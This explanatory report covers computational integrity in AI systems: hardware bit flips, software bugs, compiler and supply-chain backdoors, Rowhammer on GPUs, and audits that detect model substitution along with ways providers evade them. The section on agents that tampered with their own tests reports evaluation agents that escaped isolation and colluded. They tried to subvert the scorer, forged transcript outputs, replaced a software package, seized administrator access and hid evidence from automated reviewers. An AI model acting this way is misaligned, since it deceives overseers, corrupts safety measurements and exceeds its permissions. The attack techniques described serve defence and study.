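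For gradients, the size of the number mattered more than its place in the model. A bfloat16 number has eight exponent bits, numbered 0 to 7. Flipping bit j from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2^(2^j), and flipping it from 1 to 0 divides the number by the same factor. For example, a gradient of 2⁻²⁰ has the stored exponent 01101011. Bit 4 is 0, so flipping it makes the gradient 65,536 times too large. If the program first multiplies the gradient by 2¹⁵, the stored exponent becomes 01111010. Bit 4 is now 1, so the same flip makes the gradient 65,536 times too small, and it merely drops out of the update. Xia and colleagues therefore multiply all gradients by 2¹⁵ and undo this just before changing the weights. This was the most effective of their three protections against small faults, although it doesn't protect every bit.

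Injected faults may not resemble real ones. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated defects in a GPU's logic gates and found that most of the resulting bit-flip errors affected more than one bit. Xia and colleagues flipped four bits at a time but assumed that each fault occurs once and disappears. Every incident Lei and colleagues found came from a lasting defect that affected the same GPU again.

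### Finding the faulty chip

The most direct check is redundant execution, which means running the computation twice and comparing the results. Doing this for everything doubles the amount of computation. Ma and colleagues suggest adding one spare worker that repeats a different worker's calculation at each step. With 1,000 workers, this adds only 0.1% more computation, but the spare checks each worker only once every 1,000 steps. A worker that makes errors in 1% of its steps would go undetected for an average of 100,000 steps.

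Training already repeats some calculations. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recompute them later in the same step. Lei and colleagues store a short fingerprint of the first result and compare it with a fingerprint of the second. This comparison detected 12 of their 18 incidents. The second calculation usually runs on the same faulty chip, but the comparison still works if the fault is intermittent.

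For matrix multiplication, which takes up most of the computing, a checksum is cheaper than repetition. If C = AB, then adding up each row of C must give the same result as multiplying A by the row sums of B:

C·1 = A(B·1)

where 1 is a column of ones. Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The rows of C are (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 41 and 93. The row sums of B are 11 and 15, and multiplying A by them gives 1×11 + 2×15 = 41 and 3×11 + 4×15 = 93. If the chip had returned 51 instead of 50, the second pair would not match. Multiplying two n × n matrices in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications, and the check takes only n².

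Because of rounding, the two sides of a checksum comparison rarely match exactly, so the detector has to allow for a difference. Ma and colleagues concluded that checksums could not find faults reliably. Lei and colleagues got better results by using the 32-bit subtotals that a GPU keeps internally before it rounds the output to 16 bits. Checksums on the rounded outputs could only detect errors roughly 10,000 times larger than those detectable with the subtotals.

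Periodic chip tests are the usual alternative, but they use artificial workloads that may never trigger the fault. Zheng and colleagues found that such tests missed more than 60% of defective GPUs. Their system, SDCHunter, replays the original training steps after a suspicious event. It gives two halves of the cluster the same data and compares hashes of the results passed between stages of the model. Closer monitoring would locate the fault more precisely, but it slows training about sevenfold and can make the fault disappear by changing the timing.

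| Method | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints and sampled checksums (Lei and colleagues) | 0.86% more running time | 18 incidents found, one known miss |
| Repeated query and key calculations, monitoring and gradient scaling (Xia and colleagues) | 1.65% and 6.76% on two models | Training stayed close to normal under injected faults |
| Replay after a suspicious event (Zheng and colleagues) | Under 4% during replay | 40 defective GPUs found |
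| Manufacturer's chip tests (Lei and colleagues) | Hours out of service | 2 of 8 faulty machines found |

The last result is probably worse than average, because all eight machines had already passed such tests before entering service. Lei and colleagues cite an earlier figure of about 70%.

In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) found that repeating the latest training step when a detector caught an error largely prevented the damage in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters.

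### Three bugs in Claude

Software bugs can corrupt results on healthy chips. In August 2025, users of Anthropic's model Claude began complaining about worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three overlapping faults:

| Fault | Effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| The system sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. | Worse answers from Sonnet 4 | From August 5; fix released September 4 and fully rolled out by September 18 |
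| A wrong setting gave high probabilities to unsuitable tokens. | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code | August 25 to September 2 |
| A compiler bug disrupted the choice of the next token. | The most probable token sometimes disappeared | From late August; rolled back on September 4 for Haiku 3.5 and September 12 for Opus 3 |

The first fault initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change on August 29 to how traffic was distributed increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

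The third fault began with rounding. The model computed token probabilities in 16 bits, but the compiler, which translates source code into instructions for the chip, converted some operations to 32 bits for speed. Parts of the program then computed different answers for which token was most probable, and the program sometimes dropped that token. Anthropic had added a workaround in December 2024. When engineers fixed the mismatch in August and removed the workaround, they exposed a separate bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. The method returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes. The symptoms changed depending on unrelated operations and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic switched to an exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

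Anthropic's evaluations missed these problems partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so average scores hardly changed. The scores were also noisy, the symptoms differed between platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The company now plans to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users.

Whether the compiler bug broke computational integrity depends on whether the declared program is the source code or the compiled program. The compiled program ran as written, but it did not do what the source code specified. Hashing the weights would not have revealed the problem. Repeating the computation on a second chip with the same compiled program and batch size would not have revealed it either, because redundant execution catches only faults that the two runs don't share.

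### How much difference to allow

A verifier who demands identical results will accuse honest operators whose hardware adds numbers in a different order, but one who allows some difference will miss some errors. Zheng and colleagues found that moving a training job from 64 to 128 healthy GPUs changed the loss more than a faulty GPU did, so a tolerance wide enough to allow that change would also hide the fault.

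Xia and colleagues measured this trade-off for one of their detectors on a 1-billion-parameter model. The strictest threshold caught all 48 small faults they injected but raised false alarms on 16.5% of normal steps. A threshold 1.5 times as high cut false alarms to 1.5% but caught only 17 faults. A false alarm here only means repeating a step. In a dispute between a company and its customer, it could lead to an accusation of fraud, so a verifier would probably choose a looser threshold.

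A cheat can deliberately keep errors within a verifier's tolerance, which a random fault does only by luck. Suppose the verifier accepts a difference of up to ε in the weights at each training step. Honest rounding errors point in varying directions and, if they are independent, add up to roughly ε√T over T steps. A cheat who shifts the weights by ε in the same direction at every step can move them by εT, which is 1,000 times as far after a million steps. Requiring exact equality prevents this, but both sides must then do every sum in the same order, which in practice usually means using the same software and the same type of chip.

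## Tampering with code, weights and machines

An attacker can change the training code, the weights it produces, or the machine that runs it without touching the data. A developer downloads software libraries, compiles code, trains the model, saves checkpoints (copies of the weights at a given step), loads one into a server's memory and scores it with evaluation code. Tampering at any of these stages affects every later stage, but a hash of the training data will still match.

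### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described the hardest version of this problem in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. People can read source code, but mostly can't read the machine code that a compiler makes from it. Programmers write C compilers in C, so they need an old compiler to build a new one. Thompson's attack takes advantage of this:

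1. Add a few lines to the compiler's source code that recognise the login program and insert a secret password when compiling it.
2. Add more lines that recognise the compiler itself and insert both additions when compiling it.
3. Compile this source code, install the result, and delete the additions from the source.

The source code is now clean, but anyone who compiles it with the installed compiler gets another compiler with both additions. Reading the source of the login program or the compiler won't reveal the attack.

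In 2005, David Wheeler published diverse double-compiling, a defence against backdoored compilers. The defender compiles the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler has no hidden backdoor and compilation is deterministic, the final program matches the suspect compiler bit for bit. The test misses a backdoor only if the unrelated compiler contains a matching one.

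Language models now help to build their successors, much as compilers do. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a compromised model could pass on a secret loyalty through the training data it generates. Wheeler's test for compilers doesn't work for language models, because two uncompromised models trained on data from different teachers would never match bit for bit.

### Compilers that change a model

A machine learning compiler turns a trained model into fast code for a particular chip. In *ImpNet* (2022), Tim Clifford and colleagues modified one so that the compiled model checked its input for a trigger and, if it found one, produced the output the attacker wanted. The training data, training code and original weights were all clean, so inspecting them would not reveal the tampering. The trigger was also too unlikely for a tester to hit by chance.

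An unmodified compiler can activate a backdoor in a model. In 2025, Simin Chen and colleagues built models in which a trigger had no effect before compilation but activated the backdoor afterwards. They exploited the small numerical differences that compilers introduce when they rearrange calculations for speed. The attack worked on every triggered input across six models and three unmodified compilers. The researchers also examined 100 popular models from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, and found inputs that acted as natural triggers in 31 of them. Tests run before compilation can therefore miss behaviour that appears only in the compiled program that users get.

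### Training code and libraries

Training code can create poisoned examples that never appear in the stored dataset. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2021) demonstrates this with an attacker who changes only the code that calculates the loss and never sees the data or the finished model. For each clean batch, the altered code makes copies in memory that contain the backdoor trigger, adds the backdoor loss to the ordinary loss, and discards the copies.

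Such a change could arrive through a library, since AI developers install hundreds of them, often automatically. In March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python library that lets programs call models from many companies. They got the credentials to publish by first compromising Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran in their build process. One of the versions installed a file that Python runs every time it starts, so a victim didn't have to use the library. The code stole passwords and access keys, which is a breach of confidentiality, but it ran with all the victim's permissions and could also have changed a loss function or a checkpoint.

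Attackers can also tamper with the code that filters training data. Banerjee and Aarne describe an "algorithm swap", in which an attacker replaces a filter with a worse one so that poisoned data gets through. They suggest planting known bad examples in the data from time to time. If the filter misses them, someone may have tampered with it.

### Model files that run code

Many model files are programs. Python's pickle format, long the standard way to save PyTorch models, stores instructions for rebuilding an object. Loading the file runs these instructions, which can call any function on the computer.

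In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two models on Hugging Face whose files opened a connection to an attacker's computer. The files were broken, but the malicious instructions came first and ran before loading failed with an error. Hugging Face's scanner missed them because it checked that a file was valid before looking for dangerous instructions.

The safetensors format avoids this danger because it contains nothing to execute, only a list of names, shapes and positions followed by the raw numbers. PyTorch made a restricted loading mode the default in early 2025, but its developers later disclosed that in earlier versions a crafted file could run code even in that mode. A safe format protects the computer that loads the model, but it doesn't protect against a backdoor in the weights, because the weights are only numbers in any format.

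A model's name can also lead to the wrong file. In September 2025 Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that anyone could register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account and upload a different model at the old address. This works like the expired-domain attack, but it replaces models instead of pictures. Software that requests a specific version by its hash is safe from this attack.

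### Flipping bits in a GPU's memory

An attacker can also change the weights after a correct file has loaded. Computer memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells lie in rows. In an attack called Rowhammer, the attacker reads one row repeatedly, which makes charge leak from nearby rows and can flip a bit there before the memory next refreshes it. The result looks like the accidental bit flips described earlier, except that the attacker has some control over where they happen.

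In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) carried out the first such attack on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX A6000. The card's memory refreshes each row about every 23 milliseconds, and flipping a bit took at least 12,300 activations of a nearby row within that time. The memory also has a defence that tracks frequently used rows and refreshes their neighbours, but it could track only 16 rows at once, so the researchers overwhelmed it with decoy rows. They found eight bits they could flip in the four memory banks they tested. The same attack flipped no bits on an A100 data-centre GPU or an RTX 3080 laptop GPU.

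The researchers then attacked five image classifiers with 16-bit weights. The attacker and the victim took turns on one GPU, and the attacker arranged for the victim's weights to be stored at a weak spot in memory. Two of the four flips they tried hit the highest bit of a weight's exponent, which multiplies the weight by 65,536 and turns 0.01 into about 655. One of these flips cut ResNet50's accuracy from 80.26% to 0.02%, below the 0.1% expected from guessing among its 1,000 classes. These are the worst results from 50 attempts per model, but eight attempts were usually enough. The other two flips hit less significant bits, changed a weight by at most about 6%, and lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

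A hash of the model file would still match after this attack, because only the copy in the GPU's memory has changed. Reloading the file repairs the damage.

NVIDIA recommends error-correcting memory (ECC) against Rowhammer. ECC is off by default on the A6000, and turning it on takes up about 6.5% of the memory and slows machine learning programs by 3–10%. It would have corrected GPUHammer's single-bit flips. In each block of 16 bytes, the card can correct one flipped bit and detect two. If three bits flip, it may change the block to a wrong value without reporting an error.

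In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) found a way to hammer the target rows much harder than the decoys, which produced blocks with several flips for the first time. With ECC off, the A6000 had 114,488 flips per gigabyte, up from 16 in the 2025 attack, and an RTX A5000 had 377,552. Across four types of card, the team found 387 blocks with two flips and two blocks with three. With ECC on, the A6000 had a detected but uncorrectable error about once an hour, and each one disabled the card until it was reset. But the card kept running for about 10 milliseconds after detecting an error. The researchers used such errors to take full control of the machine despite ECC, and an attacker with that control can change the weights directly.

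All the cards in the second study are workstation models with GDDR6 memory. The A100 and the other data-centre GPUs that train the largest models use a different type of memory, with error correction inside the chips. Nobody in either study flipped a bit on one of these GPUs, but the tests covered only four banks of a single A100, which is weak evidence that it can't happen.

### Agents that tampered with their own tests

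In July 2026, models under test attacked the systems measuring them. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into a program and retrieve a secret string, or "flag", as proof. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the tasks, some of which may have no solution. Nearly all the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among these 198.

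They weren't supposed to discuss anything. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by an outside evaluator, found that about 1,200 agents had got around their isolation and set up a shared message board. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the benchmark's paper, and they expected the scorer to check each transcript (the record of an agent's actions) for a genuine break-in. A score of that kind is the output of a computation:

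score = Grade(target, transcript)

The agents built easier versions of the target programs and tried to have the test system load them. They looked for ways to interfere with the grading, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They also falsified commands or outputs in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (7%). In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" seems to have printed "SPOOFTEST". METR found only small trials, but it can't rule out having missed better forgeries.

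The effort was pointless because OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the flag, so the benchmark was also weaker than the agents believed. An agent could have received full credit by submitting a calculated flag, without showing that it could break into the program.

METR's investigation stopped at July 13, and OpenAI's technical report is the main source for later events. It describes a supply-chain attack from inside the company. Agents replaced the stored copy of a trusted software package for a related benchmark with their own version under the same name. OpenAI found no evidence that any test machine ran the replacement. On July 19, agents gained administrator access to a research cluster. They used credentials obtained there to open public connections that may have exposed part of the test environment to the internet.

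OpenAI also said that agents had targeted the automated systems that evaluate its models but had not affected the records those systems reviewed, according to Shepparton News' *OpenAI's network was hacked by its own rogue AI agents*. The reporters, Satter and Seetharaman, say the agents were trying to hide evidence of cheating from those systems. OpenAI reported "little evidence" of attempts to deceive human reviewers and didn't tell the reporters whether there had been any.

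A scorer's code and settings are part of the declared program, so changing them would break computational integrity even if nobody touched the model or the questions. Developers use these scores to decide which safeguards a model needs, so a false score could do more harm than a false answer to a user.

### Signing, rebuilding and approving

Model signing applies the signed manifest described earlier to a model's files instead of a dataset's. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a common tool for this in April 2025. The tool can record each signature in a public log built on a Merkle tree, so nobody can remove it unnoticed. The signature doesn't show how the signer made the files.

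Banerjee and Aarne want developers to sign checkpoints at every stage and regularly compare the deployed model's hash with a reference hash. To detect a Rowhammer attack, the server would have to hash the weights in the GPU's memory, and a bit flip between two checks could still affect some answers.

Reproducible builds let people check that a program was built from its published source code, which a signature can't show. The developer publishes the source code, the tools and the settings, and anyone who repeats the build should get exactly the same bits. If several people get the same bits as the published program, an attacker who changed that program must have changed all their builds too. Thompson's attack could do this if they all used the same compiler, which is why Wheeler's test needs an unrelated one.

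Most users won't rebuild anything, so they rely on build provenance, a record of which source and which process produced a program. A standard called SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades these records:

| Level | Requirement | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record exists. | Anyone can forge it. |
| 2 | A hosted build service makes and signs the record. | One build may be able to interfere with another. |
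| 3 | The service isolates builds from each other and keeps its signing keys out of their reach. | The source code itself may be malicious. |

The difference between levels mattered in a December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, a popular image-recognition library. Attackers planted malicious code in a cache that the library's build process later used. The official build service then produced two infected versions from clean source code, with accurate provenance records. Level 3 explicitly forbids letting one build poison another's cache. Days later, the attackers used a stolen credential to publish two more versions. These had no provenance record, so software that required one would have rejected them.

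Two-person approval prevents a single employee, or a thief with one employee's password, from putting a new model into service. Banerjee and Aarne add that someone independent should confirm that the deployed model is the one that was approved. The rule only works if the approvers are two real people. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and any two of those could have approved each other's changes on a system that only counted accounts. Approvals are safer if they depend on physical keys that the system's administrators can't issue.

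A tamper-evident log links its entries, so that each hash covers the new entry and the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

In a hash-chained log, changing an old entry changes every later hash, so anyone who has kept a recent hash can detect the change. But the hashes don't reveal entries that were false when they were written. The agents at OpenAI falsified outputs before they reached the transcript, so even a perfect log would have stored the false versions. To prevent this, the program that records an agent's actions must run somewhere the agent can't reach.

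### Are edits easier to notice than swaps?

Banerjee and Aarne treat direct changes to weights as a low priority because such changes leave "clear forensic signatures". They are more worried about a model swap, in which someone with access to a developer's servers replaces the approved weights with a poisoned model trained elsewhere.

Their examples of direct changes are setting weights to zero, which is visible in the file, and adding random noise, which raises the loss above that of saved checkpoints. GPUHammer fits the argument fairly well, since a bit flip either ruined the model or did almost nothing. But these changes are all blunt, and a careful attacker can choose which weights to alter. In 2020 Adnan Siraj Rakin and colleagues planted a backdoor in an image classifier by flipping 84 of its 88 million weight bits. When the trigger was added to test images, the classifier assigned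 92% of them to the attacker's chosen class. Its accuracy on images without the trigger stayed close to normal.

Language models can be edited in the same way. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security changed one matrix in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. The matrix holds about 1% of the weights. On a standard benchmark, the edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by 0.1 percentage points. Direct changes are therefore easy to notice when an attacker wants to sabotage the model, but not when the attacker wants one specific behaviour.

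Swapping in a separately trained model is not especially hard to notice either, because it differs in almost every weight and would word many answers differently. Comparing a few saved answers would probably reveal such a swap sooner than it would reveal 84 flipped bits. An attacker could avoid this by fine-tuning a copy of the approved model and swapping that in, but the replacement would then be an edited version of the original. Comparing hashes would expose all of these changes equally well.

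It matters more whether the developer has a trustworthy reference and uses it. A finished model has such a reference, though Banerjee, in a shorter essay on the same subject, concedes that developers may be moving too fast to run the checks. There is no fixed reference during training, since the weights are supposed to change at every step, so a small, well-chosen edit between two checkpoints could pass for ordinary learning.

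Banerjee and Aarne consider saving the full training state at each step, but expect storage to be the obstacle. For a model with a trillion 16-bit weights, the weights alone take 2 terabytes, so saving them at each of a million steps would take 2 million terabytes. Hashes of the same checkpoints would fit in 32 megabytes, but someone can detect a bad step from its hash only by repeating the step and getting a different result.

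## Checking which model produced an answer

A developer can hash the weights on its own servers, but a customer who uses a model over the internet receives only text. To save money, the provider may be serving a different model from the one it advertises (model substitution). A smaller model needs less computing for every token. Quantization stores the weights in a coarser number format, and going from 16 bits to 4 cuts their memory to a quarter. Secretly shortening the context, the text the model takes into account, also saves memory and computing. A provider can do any of these for only some requests, which makes the change harder to detect.

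### Evidence from commercial services

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) audited 31 endpoints (one company's service for one model) in the summer of 2024, at nine companies that sold access to Meta's Llama models. Meta publishes the weights, so the researchers could compare each endpoint's answers with those from their own copy. The answers from 11 endpoints were statistically inconsistent with the published weights, including all four of Perplexity's endpoints and three of Amazon's four. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that affect outputs. The outputs of Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from the published model's about as much as those of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from another developer. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and states that no provider saw the results before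 publication.

Resellers seem to be worse. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) cites Yage Zhang and colleagues' audit of "shadow APIs", in which about 45.8% of endpoints failed an identity check. One endpoint advertised as GPT-5 appeared to be serving GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, examined OpenRouter, a marketplace that forwards requests to many providers. In 10 of 34 cases, two providers of the same model differed from each other more than the closest 5% of pairs of different models do. Those closest pairs are unusually similar, so Bruckner overstates the result in writing that these providers differ more than two distinct models typically do. The study also found that Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, was almost indistinguishable from an open Qwen model. Even if Writer built Palmyra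 on Qwen, customers who ordered Palmyra X5 would still have received the model they ordered.

### Fraud and ordinary differences in serving

None of these statistical differences proves fraud. Rounding can change answers, as described earlier, and so can settings that providers rarely document. These include the temperature (the randomness in choosing each token), hidden default instructions, and penalties for repeating words. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, found that the developer of Qwen3.8-27B applied such a penalty on its own endpoint. When the researchers left penalties out of their list of legitimate settings, their audit flagged the developer's endpoint 26.9% of the time. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) also reports large differences between copies of the same model at reputable hosts.

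Honest mistakes can still hurt customers. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites Moonshot AI's tests of other companies that served its Kimi K2 model. Some of these companies scored only 61–72% on a rough measure of how closely their tool use matched the reference version.

Quantization is the hardest case to classify. Computational integrity requires that the output come from the declared program, but a provider that advertises "Llama 3.1 70B" without naming a number format has declared only part of a program. Gao and colleagues accepted 16-bit and 32-bit versions as faithful. Mei and colleagues also accepted 8-bit weights but put 4-bit endpoints in a separate category. The number of endpoints that count as dishonest therefore depends on which number formats the auditor accepts.

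### Comparing samples of text

The audit by Gao and colleagues used a two-sample test, which asks whether two sets of answers could have come from the same source. The auditor sends the same 20 to 25 prompts to the endpoint and to a trusted copy, and collects about ten answers per prompt from each. The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same character. The distance between the sources is then

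D = (average similarity within the trusted answers) + (average similarity within the endpoint's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets)

If both sets come from the same model, the three averages are about equal and D is near zero. If instead two answers from the same set match at 12 positions on average, and two from different sets match at 9, then D = 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. To judge whether a D of 6 could arise by chance, the auditor repeatedly compares two sets of trusted answers and counts how often D is at least that large. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

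A test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference. In simulations that compared tokens instead of characters, the median power was 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* found much lower power for quantized versions of smaller models, always below 20% and usually near 5%. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would also flag 5% of honest endpoints.

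The test is much weaker when the provider diverts only a fraction of requests. If a share ε goes to a substitute, the average difference between the endpoint and the real model shrinks by a factor of ε. D is a squared distance, so

D(ε) = ε² × D(1)

Diverting 10% of requests to another model produces only a hundredth of the signal that full substitution does, so a provider can evade the test by mixing models.

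### Fingerprints from one-word answers

Language models are bad at choosing at random, and each favours different answers. Bruckner asked 165 models for things like a random number, colour, animal or city, using ten tasks in four languages. When asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. The distribution of a model's answers is its fingerprint, which an auditor compares with one from a trusted source, such as the developer's own service.

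With all 40 combinations of task and language, the equal error rate was 7.3%. At the threshold that gives this rate, the test wrongly rejects 7.3% of honest endpoints and accepts 7.3% of substitutes. With eight combinations, or about 120 one-word answers, the equal error rate was 10.6%. These rates are good enough for choosing endpoints to investigate but not for accusing anyone. If 50 of 1,000 endpoints served a substitute, the full test would flag about 46 of them along with 69 honest ones. The test is less accurate when the trusted fingerprint comes from a different host. It excludes models that always reason before they answer, because their first visible word depends on hidden text.

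A provider could recognise the audit's questions and send only those to the real model. Bruckner replies that an auditor can reword such everyday questions endlessly, but he leaves testing whether fingerprints survive rewording to future work. He also argues that imitating a model's answers to arbitrary questions amounts to running the model. That is probably too optimistic, since Zhang and colleagues cite an attack called GhostPrint, which fine-tunes a weaker model to pass fingerprint audits.

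### When only some requests are diverted

IRIS, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, also asks for random numbers or strings, but it can look for individual suspicious answers instead of an average difference. A classifier trained on answers from known models identifies "tells", answers that the advertised model almost never gives. If the substitute gives a tell with probability q, the chance of seeing at least one in m requests is

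1 − (1 − εq)^m

If 10% of requests are diverted and the substitute's answer differs from the real model's half the time (q = 50%), an audit of 59 requests has a 95% chance of detecting the substitution. The number of requests needed grows roughly with 1/ε, where ε is the diverted share, so halving that share doubles the number. The same change would cut the two-sample test's signal to a quarter. The audit loses its advantage over that test when the substitute is closely related to the real model, because the two models then give the same answer too often.

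In simulated audits of 80 requests with 30% diverted to another model, IRIS caught the substitution 85% of the time on average and raised false alarms 1.7% of the time. The 85% average excludes 54 of the 272 pairs of models, mostly because they were too similar. IRIS also distinguished 14 of 15 pairs of real providers that served the same open model. This sensitivity makes it harder to tell fraud from ordinary differences in how providers serve a model.

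API-TAIL is designed for that problem. It needs only text from the provider, but the auditor must have the advertised model's weights:

1. Run each answer through a trusted copy of the model. For each token, compute the surprisal s = −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token.
2. Subtract the average surprisal H that the model would expect from its own choices at that position, and standardise the total for the answer: z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²), where σ² is the variance of the surprisal.
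3. Choose a single temperature for the whole batch that brings the sum of the z scores closest to zero. Honest settings tend to shift all the answers together, so this step removes most of their effect.
4. Count the answers with z above 3. Flag the endpoint if there are more than the trusted copy usually produces under any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

Mei and colleagues tested the method on endpoints whose settings they did not know. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 endpoints they considered honest. The table gives its power with 200 ordinary requests for Qwen3.8-27B:

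| Substitute | 5% diverted | 10% diverted | 25% diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside host | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

A provider could evade the audit by serving certain older releases. The same release can be easy to detect on one host and nearly impossible to detect on another. The 4-bit endpoints also passed the audit when answers were short. The researchers did not test a provider that adapts to the audit.

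### Running the model again

An auditor with the weights can get stronger evidence if the provider cooperates. In TOPLOC, which Jack Min Ong and colleagues introduced in 2025, the provider sends a compact fingerprint of its activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. The fingerprint records the 128 largest activations in the final hidden layer and their positions. The auditor runs the prompt and answer through its own copy of the model and compares the resulting activations with the fingerprint. Small rounding differences change the fingerprint only slightly, whereas they would completely change an ordinary hash.

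According to Karvonen and colleagues, TOPLOC's standard threshold misses small changes such as quantization. A more basic weakness of activation fingerprints is that they show that the real model processed the text, but not that it wrote it. A provider can generate an answer with a cheap model, run the finished answer through the real one, and send a perfect fingerprint. The researchers argue that this removes the saving, since the real model has to run anyway. But they note that a model processes finished text 3 to 5 times as fast as it generates new text, so some of the saving may remain.

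Their own method, Token-DiFR, also checks how the provider chose each token. A model gives every possible next token a score ℓ. Common serving software adds random noise g, multiplied by the temperature T, and picks the token with the highest total. A computer generates this noise from a starting number called a seed, so anyone with the same seed gets the same noise. The check works as follows:

1. The provider generates an answer using an agreed seed and settings.
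2. The verifier feeds the prompt and the whole answer through a trusted copy of the model, which gives the scores at every position in one pass.
3. The verifier recreates the noise from the seed and finds the token that it would have chosen.
4. For each token, it computes the gap δ = (ℓ + T·g for its own choice) − (ℓ + T·g for the provider's token). The gap is zero if the two agree, and the verifier caps very large gaps.
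5. It averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average from honest runs.

Suppose the verifier's totals after adding noise are 5.4 for "dog", 5.3 for "cat" and 1.2 for "fish". If the provider returned "cat", rounding could explain the gap of 0.1 from "dog", but it almost certainly couldn't explain the gap of 4.2 if the provider returned "fish".

Honest runs produced the same token as the verifier more than 98% of the time. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantization within 300 tokens with an AUC above 0.999, where 1 means perfect separation of honest and dishonest batches. Storing the model's working memory of the conversation less precisely is a subtler change, and it usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. For one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the basic test could reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the verifier used the same hardware setup as the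 provider, but not when the test had to tolerate several honest setups.

The shared seed makes Token-DiFR harder to fool than a test of average surprisal. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted a quantized model's temperature until its average surprisal matched the real model's. The surprisal test then did little better than chance, while Token-DiFR still detected the quantization. A variant called Activation-DiFR compares compressed activations and needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit quantization, but it can't check how the provider chose the tokens.

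Few customers can use the full method yet, because the provider has to let them set the seed and disclose how it adds the noise. At temperature zero there is no noise, so anyone with the weights can test a provider today. The researchers concede that a dishonest provider could serve the real model only at temperature zero and a cheaper one at other temperatures.

Outsiders can't use any of these re-execution checks on closed models such as Claude or GPT, although the developers can use them on their own servers. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes SUMMARK, a method that lets an auditor check a closed model without holding its weights, if the provider agrees to take part. For each model, the auditor trains a small add-on that makes the model's reasoning summaries favour a secret set of words, then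 checks published summaries for those words. The researchers acknowledge that this verifies only the summary, so a provider could write the summary with the real model and the answer with another.

### Committing before the auditor chooses

Several of these evasions work because the provider can treat the auditor differently from its customers. In SVIP, a 2024 method by Yifan Sun and colleagues, the provider returns a secret transformation of the model's internal state when the verifier asks for it. Liu (2026), in *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs*, points out that a provider can compute this with the real model while serving customers from a substitute.

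In Liu's solution, the provider publishes the root of a Merkle tree with each answer, which commits it to a summary of the model's internal state at every token. The summary lists the 32 strongest features found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks an internal state down into simpler patterns. The verifier chooses random positions to open only after the provider has committed. In tests on models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, the check rejected all 17 simulated attackers, all of which evaded an SVIP-style check. The commitment added at most 2.1% to running time when the provider processed 32 requests together.

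Liu concedes that a provider can still serve the substitute and run the real model alongside it to produce the commitment. On the one system tested, this took 97% as long as honest service and so saved little time, though the savings could differ on other hardware. Liu also does not claim to detect a substitute fully retrained to imitate the real model's features.

In March 2026, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, proposed a scheme in which the verifier needs neither the weights nor enough computing power to run the model:

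1. After training, someone trustworthy publishes a commitment to the weights.
2. With each answer, the provider sends a commitment to all the activations it computed.
3. The verifier picks a random activation a_j in the output layer. The provider opens it, along with the activations a_i that feed into it and the weights w_ij that connect them.
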